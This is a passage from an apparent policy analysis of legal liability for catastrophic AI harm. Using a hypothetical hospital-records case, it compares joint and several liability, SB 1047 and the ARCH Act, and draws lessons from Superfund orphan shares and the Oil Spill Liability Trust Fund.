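The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends this arrangement by arguing that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which have little ability to test or fix the models. It adds that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few laboratories hold the evidence. The argument about smaller firms fits closed models better than open ones, because B and C can test and change A's weights, while A has almost no influence over what they do with them. The argument about evidence is stronger, because published weights do not show which safety tests A skipped.

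A clause on open weights makes the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the released model, or of a model derived from it, within five years of release. The bill's general rule has no foreseeability requirement or time limit. The draft doesn't make clear which rule applies if an unmodified copy causes a disaster in the sixth year. For derivatives, the limit seems to be five years, so if A had released its weights in 2025 and B's version had wrecked the hospital's records in 2031, A would probably owe nothing under the clause.

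The bill requires no insurance and creates no fund. If A had closed, was a university or had trained its model with less computing power, the victims would have to sue C under ordinary law. Companies that can afford training runs large enough for the bill to cover could often pay $100m, but not the $200bn for the catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example. The joint rule would help only if another solvent frontier developer had worked on the model.

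### When a fine-tuned model becomes someone else's

Two years earlier, California legislators had tried to define when a modified model becomes the modifier's responsibility. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100m. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10m, would have become the developer of a new covered model. A model fine-tuned below that threshold would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to stop it posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

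The fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the computing power needed to bring a model under the bill. Small firms rarely come close to that, so B's derivative would have remained A's responsibility. But the bill's literal definition of a derivative covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10m, which would have excluded B's cheap version. The rest of the bill suggests that legislators did not intend this gap.

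SB 1047 was still much milder than the ARCH Act. It required only reasonable care, so a careful A would have owed nothing for B's mistakes. It let the attorney general sue but gave victims no new right to do so. Where it set a dollar figure for critical harm, the minimum was $500m.

The two bills also treat large modifications differently. Under SB 1047, the firm that made the modification became the developer of the new model. Under the ARCH Act, a second frontier developer joins the chain and the original one stays liable. SB 1047's approach gave base developers more certainty, but it relied on computing power, which is a poor measure of danger because stripping out a model's safeguards takes very little of it. The EU's AI Act instead assigns responsibility based on the change itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system counts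 as its provider.

SB 1047 also dealt with thinly funded subsidiaries. If affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability, and this would frustrate recovery, courts would have had to disregard the structure and hold them jointly liable. The ARCH Act covers a parent only if it has day-to-day managerial authority over the AI work, so a parent that leaves its subsidiary to manage its own models would not be covered.

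### Full payment and the choice of partners

The main argument for the joint rule is that someone has to bear B's share, and in the hospital case the victims are the only ones who did nothing wrong. The rule also spares them a dispute they would find hard to win. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that it is difficult to prove each firm's contribution when one trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third deploys it. Under the joint rule, the victims have to show that a firm's wrongdoing contributed to the harm, and the firms can dispute their shares among themselves.

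The percentages are also less reliable than they look. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 people in the United States written accounts of AI accidents and asked them to divide the fault. Some 36% blamed the AI system itself in at least one case. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 cases they analysed, at least part of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed the system. Much of this was a proportional increase in everyone's share, but in 26 of 95 cases the user's or victim's share grew by more than that. Under several liability, shifting fault to users can reduce what the victim collects, because users usually have less money than companies. The joint rule prevents that loss, but it does not help when jurors shift fault to the victim.

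Supporters also expect the rule to make firms choose their partners more carefully. Suppose the hospital accident has a 1% chance of occurring, and C can buy its model from B or from an equally careful competitor with full insurance. Under several liability, C's expected cost is $200,000 either way. Under the joint rule, it is $400,000 with B and $200,000 with the competitor, so C would pay up to $200,000 more to buy from the competitor.

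The joint rule can influence what A releases, or whether it releases anything, but it cannot help A pick better modifiers, because B can download the weights without A's approval.

### Small shares, deep pockets and lack of control

Under the joint rule, a defendant 1% at fault may have to pay nearly everything. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim and a rich defendant are each 1% at fault and a poor defendant is 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. Lawyers therefore have a reason to look for any wealthy company connected to the accident, and a well-known base developer is connected to every derivative of its model.

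A jury might also find a rich company slightly at fault to make sure the victim gets paid. In the experiment, participants assigned the deployer no fault in 58 judgments before learning about the joint rule, and afterwards changed only two of these to give it some. This is only mildly reassuring, because participants decided alone and were not told who could pay. Real jurors deliberate together and may guess that a famous company has more money than a start-up that never came to court.

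Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for those who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. They expect developers and deployers, as corporations, to divide the risk between themselves by contract. That expectation is less realistic when A publishes free weights and C gets them through B. Their rule would clearly cover C but might not cover A, while the ARCH Act covers A and exempts C.

The base developer's lack of control is a serious objection to the ARCH Act because A would pay even if it had been careful and B had caused all the danger. The objection is weaker when the joint rule applies only to careless firms. A would then owe B's share only if its own carelessness had contributed to the accident, and it would have known before release that it could not supervise modifiers. Even so, A would pay $60m while bearing 30% of the fault. Williams and colleagues expect governments will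 need to make base developers reduce the risks from later modifications, but warn that such duties could lead those developers to restrict useful changes too.

### When one of the defendants may be insolvent

The joint rule can make a moderately wealthy firm less careful. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, model two firms that dump waste at the same site, one of which has no money. If the other firm is rich, the joint rule makes it dump less, because it would have to pay for the whole clean-up. If it has only modest assets, the whole bill may be more than it could pay, so it has no reason to limit its dumping. They call this a "domino" effect because one firm's insolvency leads the other to act as if it were insolvent too.

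Suppose strict liability applies and A is choosing between two releases, each with a 10% chance of an accident. An accident would cause $100m of harm with the risky release and $50m with the safer one. The risky release earns A's owners an extra $1.2m, which they withdraw at once. B can pay nothing and C can pay its part. Under several liability, A would owe $30m after an accident with the risky release and $15m with the safer one, so the safer release is worthwhile only if A has more than $27m. Under the joint rule, A would owe $60m with the risky release and $30m with the safer one, so the safer release is worthwhile only if A has more than $42m. If A's assets are between $27m and $42m, A would choose the safer release under several liability and the risky one under the joint rule. A much richer A would choose the safer release under either rule, but would have a stronger reason to do so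 under the joint rule.

Many claims end in settlement, and insolvency affects those too. Kornhauser and Revesz consider a $100 claim against two equally at-fault defendants, where the plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning against each. If the two outcomes are independent, the plaintiff's expected recovery at trial is $50 under several liability and $75 under joint and several liability, because winning against either defendant lets the plaintiff collect the full $100.

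The joint rule makes settlement harder when the plaintiff could win against one defendant and lose against the other. Suppose the plaintiff is owed $100 and offers to settle with each defendant for $37.50. If one accepts, the other has a 50% chance of owing the remaining $62.50, an expected cost of $31.25, so it prefers a trial. But if the plaintiff is bound to win or lose against both together, the joint rule makes settlement more likely than several liability does. Claims against A and C would fall between these cases, because both depend on proof that the model corrupted the records, but A's carelessness in testing and C's carelessness in installing the agent are separate questions.

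The joint rule stops discouraging settlement when one defendant is poor enough. If one of the two defendants has only $40, the plaintiff can expect $60 at trial. Settling with the poor defendant for $20 and the other for $40 gives the same amount, so settling leaves no one worse off. Compared with a case where both defendants could pay in full, the poor defendant's expected payment is $17.50 lower, the other's is only $2.50 higher, and the plaintiff's expected recovery is $15 lower.

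Kornhauser and Revesz use this kind of reasoning to argue that, contrary to common belief, the other defendants do not bear the whole cost of an insolvency under the joint rule. The plaintiff bears some of it, because they may win only against the defendant who cannot pay. In the hospital case, suppose the victims had an independent 50% chance of winning against each of the three firms. Under the joint rule, they could expect to recover $87.5m if B were solvent and $75m if it were insolvent. Under several liability, the figures would be $50m and $25m. The joint rule therefore halves what B's insolvency costs them, from $25m to $12.5m.

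The defendants also share the extra payment unevenly. If the plaintiff has an independent 50% chance of winning against each defendant and fault is split 25% to 75%, the less culpable defendant expects to pay $31.25 and the other $43.75, although the first caused only a third as much harm as the second. Kornhauser and Revesz argue that whether it is fair to make defendants pay more depends on why the plaintiff might lose. If the defendants are responsible but this is hard to prove, the joint rule brings their expected payments closer to the harm they caused. If there is real doubt about whether they are responsible, the rule makes them pay too much. AI cases will often involve both problems, because missing logs make a good claim hard to prove, but a victim may also sue a base developer whose work had little to do with the accident.

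A low settlement by one defendant can also increase what the others owe. Suppose C settles with the hospital's victims for $10m. If courts subtract only the amount paid, as in Kornhauser and Revesz's model, A owes the other $90m and cannot claim contribution from C. In *McDermott, Inc. v. AmClyde*, a 1994 maritime case, the U.S. Supreme Court instead reduced the claim by the settling defendant's share of fault. A would then owe $80m, its own $30m plus B's $50m, and the victims would receive $90m in total. C has a strong reason to settle early under either approach, since it would otherwise bear $40m. Under the *McDermott* rule, though, the victims have a reason to hold out for more, because they bear the cost of a low settlement.

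## How Superfund handles the shares of vanished polluters

The joint rule passes a failed firm's share to the firms that can still pay. It cannot help when every firm has failed, and it can leave the last solvent firm paying everyone's share. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), known as Superfund, addresses both problems. Congress passed it in 1980, after badly contaminated places such as Love Canal in New York raised the question of whether the federal government should clean them up. The act made the companies connected to a waste site liable for cleaning it, and it created a trust fund for sites where nobody liable could pay. In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, added a discount for companies that clean up after vanished ones.

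### Who has to pay for a contaminated site

CERCLA makes four classes of people and companies liable for a site: its current owners and operators, anyone who owned or operated it when the dumping took place, anyone who arranged for the disposal of hazardous substances there, and transporters who chose the site (*Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2009). Liability is strict and retroactive. A company can owe the whole cost of a clean-up because of a small amount of waste it sent away decades earlier, legally and with reasonable care (Hedeman, Cannon and Friedland, *Superfund Transaction Costs*, 1991).

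EPA can order these parties to clean up a site, or do the work itself and sue them for the cost. Congress defined the classes of liable parties broadly to keep taxpayers from paying, according to the Congressional Research Service's guide to the statute, *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act*. If EPA cannot find a liable party that can pay, the trust fund covers the clean-up, and the state contributes to long-term work.

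The statute covers clean-up costs, damage to natural resources and certain health studies. It does not cover personal injury, so someone who falls ill from contaminated well water has to bring an ordinary tort claim. Moffa (2023), in *From Comprehensive Liability to Climate Liability*, cites a study group set up under the act, which had concluded by 1983 that private claimants faced substantial barriers to recovering for injury and property damage.

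In the hospital case, a law copied from CERCLA would therefore cover the agencies' emergency spending and the cost of restoring the records. It would not cover the income the hospital lost while its systems were down, or harm to a patient who got the wrong drug. To keep the figures comparable, the calculations below treat the hospital's whole $85m as restoration, which overstates what the scheme would cover.

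### When a company can limit itself to its own part

Companies that together cause a single harm each owe the whole cost of it, unless one of them can prove a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. In *Burlington Northern*, the Supreme Court accepted a rough estimate as a reasonable basis.

Brown & Bryant distributed farm chemicals in Arvin, California, for 28 years and spilled them throughout that time. It leased part of its site from two railway companies. By 1989 it was insolvent, and by 1998 the state and federal governments had spent more than $8m on the contamination. They sued the railways, as owners of the leased land, and Shell, which had sold Brown & Bryant a pesticide.

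The trial judge calculated the railways' share by multiplying three fractions. Their land made up 19% of the site, Brown & Bryant had leased it for 45% of the time the company was in business, and the two chemicals that needed cleaning up there accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. The result was about 6%, which the judge raised to 9% to allow for errors. An appeals court thought these estimates too crude and held the railways liable for everything. The Supreme Court restored the 9% by eight votes to one.

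Nine percent of the $8m in costs is $720,000. The governments could not collect the rest from Brown & Bryant, and the court found Shell not liable. The law firm Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009) described the ruling as a stark shift away from joint liability that left the government "without recourse for a substantial orphan share". A successful divisibility defence has the same effect as several liability, except that here the public bears the missing share because the government has already paid for the work.

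The court also held that judges may consider fairness only later, when liable companies seek contribution from each other. At this stage, a defendant has to show how much of the harm it caused. So A and C could not escape joint liability by pointing out that they were 30% and 20% at fault. They would need evidence of who caused which damage, for example that C's own code had ruined the pharmacy records and B's model had ruined the rest.

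Shell's part of the case matters even more for open weights. Shell knew its pesticide often spilled during deliveries, but the court held that a company that sells a useful product, knowing some of it will spill, has not "arranged for" its disposal. Shell had given its distributors safety manuals and discounts for better equipment. Justice Ginsburg dissented because Shell had required its distributors to store the chemical in bulk, specified the equipment for unloading it, and caused spills at every delivery for more than 20 years.

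Like Shell, a base developer supplies something useful, knows that some people will handle it badly, and may publish a safety guide. A has less control over B than Shell had over Brown & Bryant, so even Ginsburg's reasoning might not make A liable. If legislators copied the four classes word for word, they could leave out the company that released the weights, and C might have to pay the whole $100m.

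### What EPA counts as an orphan share

EPA's *Interim Guidance on Orphan Share Compensation for Settlors* (1996) offers solvent companies some relief from the shares of insolvent ones if they agree to carry out the clean-up. The agency wanted to make the programme fairer, reduce litigation and get sites cleaned sooner. The guidance is not a regulation and gives companies no legal right to this relief. It is still labelled interim, and EPA's *Orphan Share Compensation* page, updated in February 2026, still links to it.

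EPA staff use the definition in the agency's *Orphan Share Superfund Reform Questions and Answers* (2001). A share is an orphan share only if it belongs to an identified party that is potentially liable, is insolvent or defunct, and has no affiliate that could be made to pay.

"Insolvent" here means that a party cannot pay anything without undue hardship, whatever its status in bankruptcy law. A company that can pay $100 towards a $1m share is an orphan. One that can pay $250,000 probably is not, in which case the other companies get no discount for the missing $750,000. A bankrupt company that pays its creditors ten cents on the dollar may or may not be an orphan, depending on the size of its share.

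A party is "defunct" if it has closed and distributed all its assets. EPA may also treat a company as defunct if a proper search fails to find it, for example by writing to its last known address and checking business databases. Before calling a party an orphan, staff look for insurance, a successor, and a parent company or officer who could be liable on a credible legal theory. They count foreign assets if there is a reasonable prospect of reaching them, so a company whose money is all out of reach abroad might qualify as an orphan, though EPA does not say this explicitly.

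The solvent companies bear the full cost of waste that nobody can trace to an identified party. They also get no discount for the shares of parties that EPA does not normally pursue, such as people who contributed tiny amounts or only household rubbish.

B, a dissolved company with no assets and no parent, fits the definition. An anonymous person who removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result would not, because nobody has identified them. A and C would then pay that person's full share. The Congressional Research Service uses "orphan shares" more loosely, for whatever the government pays because liable parties cannot be found or cannot pay. EPA's narrower definition works well enough when a landfill's records name the customer who sent a drum of solvent, but it leaves out unidentified culprits, whom open weights make much more likely.

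Exemptions also shift costs to solvent firms. Congress relieved small contributors of Superfund liability in 2002, and an AI law would probably do the same for hobbyists who share fine-tuned models. If that law also copied EPA's definition of an orphan share, solvent firms would bear the hobbyists' shares without a discount.

### Working out the discount

EPA's regional office first makes a rough estimate of the orphan share from information that is easy to obtain, and a range is often enough. The office can use the Gore factors, which courts rely on to divide clean-up costs: the amount of hazardous material each party contributed, how toxic it was, how involved the party was, how much care it took and how much it cooperated with the authorities. The 2001 document adds how easily the substance spreads and how much the party profited. Staff may ask the solvent companies for their own estimate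 but cannot rely on it alone, since those companies gain from a larger orphan share.

The discount cannot exceed the lowest of three amounts. The limits below assume that the agencies in the hospital case had spent their $15m and expected no further costs of supervising the work.

| Limit | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan share of all the costs | 50% of $100m | $50m |
| A quarter of the cost of the remedy | 25% of $85m | $21.25m |
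| The government's unrecovered past costs and future oversight costs | $15m + $0 | $15m |

A and C would therefore get $15m off and pay $85m. The agencies give up their claim for the $15m they have already spent, rather than paying the companies. EPA chose this method and set the 25% limit because Congress had let the Superfund taxes lapse and had provided no separate money for orphan shares, so any cash payment would have come out of the budget for cleaning up other sites.

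If A and C divided the $85m in proportion to their fault, A would pay $51m and C $34m. The table compares this with the two rules from earlier sections.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability | Superfund settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | $30m | $60m | $51m |
| C pays | $20m | $40m | $34m |
| Hospital bears | $42.5m | $0 | $0 |
| Agencies bear | $7.5m | $0 | $15m |

The public pays $15m of B's $50m share, and A and C pay the other $35m. The subsidy is modest, and its size has little to do with how much of the harm B caused. If the agencies had spent only $2m, A and C would get $2m off and still pay $85m. If A had vanished too, the orphan share would be 80% but the discount would still be $15m, so C would pay $85m for an accident that was 20% its fault. Whenever the government's own costs are the lowest limit, the settling companies pay for the entire remedy, however small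 their share of the blame.

EPA recognises that the gap between the orphan share and the discount can be large. Its staff can look for other funding, such as an agreement in which the trust fund pays part of the cost, or money left in an account from earlier settlements at the same site. They can also give up more of the government's claim for reasons unrelated to orphan shares, such as a weak case. Headquarters in Washington must approve the offer first if the remedy costs more than $30m, so it would have to approve the hospital settlement.

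The formula has one practical advantage, which is that the insolvent party's exact share doesn't always matter. In the hospital case, the lowest limit is $15m whether B's share is 50%, 40% or 20%. EPA tells its staff not to search hard for insolvent parties when one of the other two limits will clearly decide the result. This is useful for AI accidents, where people divide fault unreliably, because nobody has to settle the exact percentage before the work starts.

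The 25% limit determines the discount when the remedy is cheap. Suppose restoring records accounted for only $40m of the hospital's loss. A quarter of that is $10m, less than the agencies' $15m, so A and C would get $10m off the $55m total and pay $45m. The hospital would have to pursue its other $45m through tort law, where financial losses are difficult to recover.

### Who can get it, and when

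EPA offers the discount only to companies that settle, and pursues the others jointly and severally for everything. If A settled and C refused, the agencies could still sue C for the $15m they had stopped claiming from A. Companies that agree to do the cleanup work can normally expect the full discount, although EPA may offer less if they have been uncooperative or have treated smaller parties unfairly.

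The discount is also unavailable at sites where every liable party is a past or present owner or operator. If three companies owned a factory in turn and the first two have dissolved, the third gets no discount for their shares. EPA says it preferred to spend limited money on sites with many parties, where arguments over shares cost the most. If even one outside company had sent waste to the factory, the whole site would be eligible, and the surviving owner would benefit too. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that bought a failed developer and kept running its model would get no help with that developer's share, while a company that built on an outsider's weights might.

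The 1996 guidance applied when companies agreed to do future work. EPA's *Addendum to the "Interim CERCLA Settlement Policy"* (1997) extended it to cases in which the government has already cleaned up a site and is seeking to recover its costs. In these cases the discount is optional, and the orphan share has to be significant. Companies that turned down an earlier offer generally get no discount, and the rest generally get no more than they would have received for doing the work themselves.

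Without that last condition, companies could save money by refusing to do the work. Suppose A and C refused to restore the hospital's records, and the agencies did it for $85m and then sued for the full $100m. The government's past costs would be $100m, so the limit based on them would no longer reduce the discount. The 25% limit would apply instead, giving A and C $21.25m off rather than $15m, a gain of $6.25m. EPA prevents this by calculating the limit as of when the companies could have agreed to do the work, which keeps the discount at $15m.

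### Where the money comes from

When no liable party remains, the discount is irrelevant and the trust fund has to pay. The fund's record since 1995 is a reason for caution in planning a similar one.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025), Congress originally financed the fund with a tax on oil (9.7 cents a barrel in its last years), a tax on 42 basic chemicals and, from 1986, a small tax on the income of larger corporations. These taxes expired at the end of 1995, and EPA had spent the last of the receipts by the end of fiscal year 2003. For most of the next two decades, the fund's money came mainly from general taxation.

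The chemical tax returned in July 2022 at twice the old rates, and the oil tax in January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel, adjusted each year for inflation. The two taxes raised much less than expected.

| Tax | Forecast for fiscal 2024 | Receipts reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | $1,690m | $473m |
| Oil and petroleum | $858m | $732m |
| Total | $2,548m | $1,205m |

A later count puts the total at $1.44bn, still far below the forecast. The chemical tax accounts for most of the gap. *Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024) quotes a trade group that blamed complicated, unfinished tax rules and suggested that importers may have stopped bringing in some products. The Treasury called such forecasting errors normal for a new tax. Revenue from an AI levy would also be hard to forecast at first, with less experience to go on.

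The shortfall matters because Congress cut the fund's ordinary appropriation, expecting the taxes to replace it. Gómez of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told a Senate committee in *Superfund* (2025) that annual appropriations fell from about $2.6bn in 1999 to about $537m in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the decline in funding, since the $1.44bn of tax money was also available in 2024. For fiscal 2026, EPA (2025) asked Congress for $282.7m, about $255m less than the year before.

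Opinions differ on whether the fund is short of money. Susan Bodine, who ran EPA's waste office under George W. Bush, told Bogardus and Borst that EPA was failing to spend the money it had, and she expected an uncommitted balance of $6bn in 2025. Mathy Stanislaus, who ran the same office under Barack Obama, remembered "tremendous backlogs" before the taxes came back. Both can be right, because $3.5bn from the 2021 infrastructure law cleared the backlog. EPA had assigned all of that money by early 2024.

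The Superfund taxes may not last. The chemical tax expires at the end of 2031. Borst (2026), in *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*, reported that Republicans in both chambers had reintroduced bills to abolish the oil tax. The House version, the *Pay Less at the Pump Act of 2026*, went to the Ways and Means Committee in February. Senator John Hoeven, a sponsor, argues in *Hoeven, Barrasso Introduce the Pay Less at the Pump Act* (2026) that the tax raises prices for families and businesses.

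Supporters of the taxes see them as a way to make polluters pay in advance, before some go bankrupt. Critics reply that a company owes the tax even if it has never spilled anything, and that a company that also has to clean up a site may pay for more than the harm it did. Both arguments would also come up over a levy on AI developers. Careful developers would pay for harm caused by careless ones, but the careless ones might no longer exist when payment was due.

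### Delay and legal costs

As of March 2025, Gómez counted 1,340 active sites on the National Priorities List, EPA's register of the worst contamination, and 459 that needed no more work. About 90% of the active sites are not federal property. He lists many causes of delay, including newly discovered contamination, technical difficulty, shortages of staff and money, and a lack of responsible parties able to contribute.

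The joint rule has also caused much delay and expense itself. As Hedeman and colleagues described the process in 1991, EPA would name a few companies, which hired investigators to find others to share the bill, and those others resisted. At the Lone Pine landfill in New Jersey, EPA wrote to 14 companies in July 1982. More than two years later it notified another 142, whom the first group had helped to find, and the number eventually passed 300. Companies also commissioned their own studies to check EPA's, in case they went to court. On average, 43 months passed between EPA learning of a site and putting it on the list, before any long-term clean-up could begin.

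Two of these writers had held senior posts in the programme, but by then they were in private practice and had written the original report for American International Group, an insurer with a strong interest in changing the law. *Fixing Superfund*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Dixon, 1994), also found large costs. It estimated that 32% of what liable parties had spent through 1991 went on transaction costs, meaning the cost of arguing over who should pay. For insurers the figure was 88% of outlays between 1986 and 1989. Overall, about $4bn of the $11.3bn that private companies had spent did not go towards cleaning up sites. Dixon expected the share to settle at between 23% and 31% once the clean-ups were finished.

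If A and C spent 32% of their money this way, the $85m restoration of the hospital's records would cost them about $125m in total. That share would be unusually high for three firms and one accident, since much of the expense at Superfund sites came from having dozens or hundreds of parties. A case involving a popular model with many contributors could come closer to 32%.

GAO's *Superfund* (2009) found that the number of new court cases filed under the programme each year fell by almost half between 1994 and 2007. Through 2007, 80% of EPA's completed enforcement actions ended in agreements, worth an estimated $29.9bn in work, repaid costs and other results. The orphan share discount may have helped, as one of several ways EPA was promoting settlements at the time. GAO also credits court rulings that settled open questions and a fall in the number of new sites, so the discount's effect is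 unclear from these figures.

GAO could not determine how many sites had no solvent party because EPA's data were too poor. It recommended that EPA collect this information and report it to Congress, but EPA disagreed. Nearly thirty years into the programme, Congress was setting its budget without knowing how much of the cleanup cost the fund would have to cover. Legislators designing an AI fund would know even less, because there are hardly any past accidents to count.

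### What would carry over to AI

Parts of Superfund would suit the hospital case well. The hospital is a fixed place, its damage has a definite end, and an agency can start work before anyone knows who was responsible. The statute also gives the government a clear right to recover its costs, whereas the agencies might recover none of their $15m through an ordinary tort claim. If A, B and C had all vanished, or if investigators never found out which model the agent ran on, the trust fund could still pay to restore the records.

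A landfill stays where it is, and EPA can take the site off the Superfund list once workers have removed or sealed the waste. But restoring one hospital's records would leave every other copy of B's derivative in use, and the fund would keep paying for accidents from the same source.

Measuring contributions would also be harder. The judge in *Burlington Northern* could divide the harm using acres, years and types of chemical. There are no comparable figures for a model, since the proportion of its weights that came from A or B is a poor guide to who caused the damage. Defendants would rarely be able to divide the harm, so most cases would end in full joint liability. This would help victims, but A and C would lose a defence that has sometimes saved companies from paying for a whole site.

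Legislators would also need to rewrite CERCLA's classes of liable party. The government can usually find a landowner, and the railways had to pay because they owned land that someone else's business used. In the hospital case, the hospital owns the contaminated property, so a literal copy of CERCLA would make the victim strictly liable for its own corrupted records. Congress has had to protect various owners who did nothing wrong, and an AI law would have to exclude victims from the start and name base developers, modifiers and deployers directly.

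Retroactive liability would be appealing because many powerful weights are already public. It would let victims of old models sue any developers that still existed. It could not make past releases safer, though a developer that expected such a law might be more careful today.

Moffa has proposed a scheme modelled on CERCLA that would make fossil fuel producers pay for adapting to climate change. He argues that adaptation costs, like clean-up costs, are unavoidable, and that it is efficient to charge the relatively few companies at the root of the problem. Base developers are also few, which is a point in favour of charging them, but unlike fossil fuel producers, they may share the blame with unknown people who modified their models. Moffa finds it hard to imagine Congress passing a scheme like CERCLA today.

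The most serious mismatch is that Superfund pays to restore places, while the worst AI harms may be to people. After the South Korean attacks, a fund of this design might have paid to repair the financial firms' systems, but it would have paid nothing to the roughly 67,000 people whose data the attackers took.

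## How the oil spill fund pays when the spiller does not

Superfund mainly pays to restore places, but the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund also compensates people and businesses, such as fishermen who lose their income. Congress created the fund in 1986 but authorised spending from it only after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. The *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* determines who is liable for a spill, how much they can owe and when the fund pays instead.

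### Strict liability up to a limit

The Act makes the "responsible party" strictly liable for the cost of removing the oil and for certain kinds of damage. For a ship, the responsible party is anyone who owns it, operates it or charters it with full control. For an offshore well, it is the company that holds the lease or permit for that part of the seabed. Multiple responsible parties are jointly and severally liable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* (2010). A responsible party can avoid liability only by proving that the sole cause of the spill was an unpreventable natural disaster, an act of war, or a third party with whom it had no contract. If it blames a third party, it must also show that it took due care and guarded against what others might foreseeably do.

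The responsible party's liability is usually capped. For ships, the cap depends mostly on tonnage. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* put the cap for a double-hulled tanker the size of the Exxon Valdez at $190m in 2011. The operator of an offshore well owed all the removal costs but at most $75m for other damage. The Act requires the government to adjust the caps for inflation at least every three years, but in 2011 the offshore cap was still at its 1990 level. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $125m.

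A responsible party loses its liability limit if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule caused the spill, even if an employee or contractor was at fault. It also loses the limit if it fails to report a spill it knows about, refuses to cooperate with the clean-up or disobeys a removal order without good reason. Establishing whether any of this happened can take a long time, and the National Pollution Funds Center, the Coast Guard office that runs the fund, has found that limits are "not usually well defined until long after response".

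Owners or operators of ships over 300 gross tons must also prove in advance that they can pay up to their liability limit, usually with insurance. The limit makes insurance easier to arrange, because the insurer knows the most it is likely to owe.

### How victims claim

After a spill, the Coast Guard tries to identify the source, then notifies the responsible party and its guarantor, which is usually an insurer. They must then advertise how victims can file claims, unless they deny within five days that the oil came from that source.

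Under the U.S. Code, most victims must claim from the responsible party first. If it denies liability, or has not settled the claim within 90 days, the victim can sue or apply to the fund. The fund cannot approve a claim while the victim has a lawsuit pending for the same costs. Victims can claim for short-term losses without giving up the rest of their claim. If the responsible party pays only part of what they are owed, they can ask the fund for the remainder.

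Victims can claim directly from the fund when the government cannot identify the source of a spill, or when the responsible party and its guarantor both deny that the source was theirs. A state governor can also apply directly for the state's removal costs. American victims can claim directly when oil from a foreign offshore installation causes damage that the fund covers, so they do not have to pursue a company abroad first.

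The fund can pay up to $1.5bn for one incident. Congress used a defence bill for fiscal 2023 to raise this cap from $1bn, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). Up to $150m a year is available without a new vote, so the government can start cleaning up before liability is settled. After the fund pays a claim, the government takes over the victim's right to recover from the responsible party.

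The fund often has nobody to recover its costs from. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that officials cannot identify the source or a responsible party in nearly half of all spills. The costs of spills from land are also hard to recover, because many of the pipelines, tanks and wells involved are abandoned or uninsured. The Coast Guard has recovered only $7m to $14m a year of what the fund pays out.

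The fund therefore already covers cases in which nobody can identify the polluter, which Superfund's orphan share discount leaves out. The Coast Guard still requires claimants to show that oil caused their losses and to document the costs. They do not need a lawyer, but the fund will not pay the fees if they hire one.

### What the limits cost the fund

The fund also pays when the spiller is known and solvent. The Congressional Research Service explains that the fund covers costs above the responsible party's liability limit, up to the cap for one incident. If a tanker with a $190m limit caused $400m of removal costs and damage, the fund could pay the other $210m, even if the owner could afford the full amount.

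A shipowner that spends more on the clean-up than its liability limit can ask the fund to reimburse the difference. This gives the owner a reason to keep working after it reaches the limit, although it may stop then if it hands over to the authorities properly.

A 2007 audit by the Government Accountability Office counted 51 spills since 1990 that cost more than $1m, about 2% of all spills. Only ten of them led to claims on the fund for costs above the liability limit. A fund can cover these rare large spills if they are not too large.

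Critics see the liability limits as a subsidy to the oil industry and argue that a company with less to lose will be less careful. Defenders reply that insurers may be unable to cover much higher sums, and that only the largest companies could then operate offshore. In September 2010, the insurer Munich Re advertised cover of $10bn to $20bn, which suggests that the insurance market can adapt. Raising a limit may achieve little unless companies must also prove they can pay more, since a company could meet its legal requirements and still go bankrupt long before paying for the damage.

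### BP could pay and Taylor Energy could not

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 crew members and starting the largest oil spill in American waters. BP, which held the lease, could have argued that its liability was limited to $75m plus removal costs, but it agreed to pay claims without relying on the limit and promised $20bn for a separate claims facility. BP and other companies eventually paid about $67bn in 2018 dollars.

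By February 2011, the facility had paid about $3.4bn on 38% of the 680,200 claims submitted. Many claimants complained that the payments were too small or too slow. Members of Congress proposed shortening the 90-day wait before victims could turn to the fund, in many cases to 45 days.

The fund played only a small part but still came close to its cap. By November 2010 it had spent or committed more than $690m of the $1bn it could then pay for one incident. BP reimbursed most of this, but reimbursements do not count towards the cap. If BP had refused to pay and its liability limit had held, the fund could have spent another $310m at most. Raising the cap alone would not have been enough, because the fund held only about $1.7bn.

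Taylor Energy was much smaller. A hurricane destroyed its platform off Louisiana in 2004, and its wells were still leaking 17 years later. The company asked the fund to reimburse $353m of its spill costs and sued when the Coast Guard refused. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taylor Energy Company to Pay Over $43 Million and Transfer $432 Million*, the company agreed in December 2021 to drop its lawsuits and hand over all its remaining assets.

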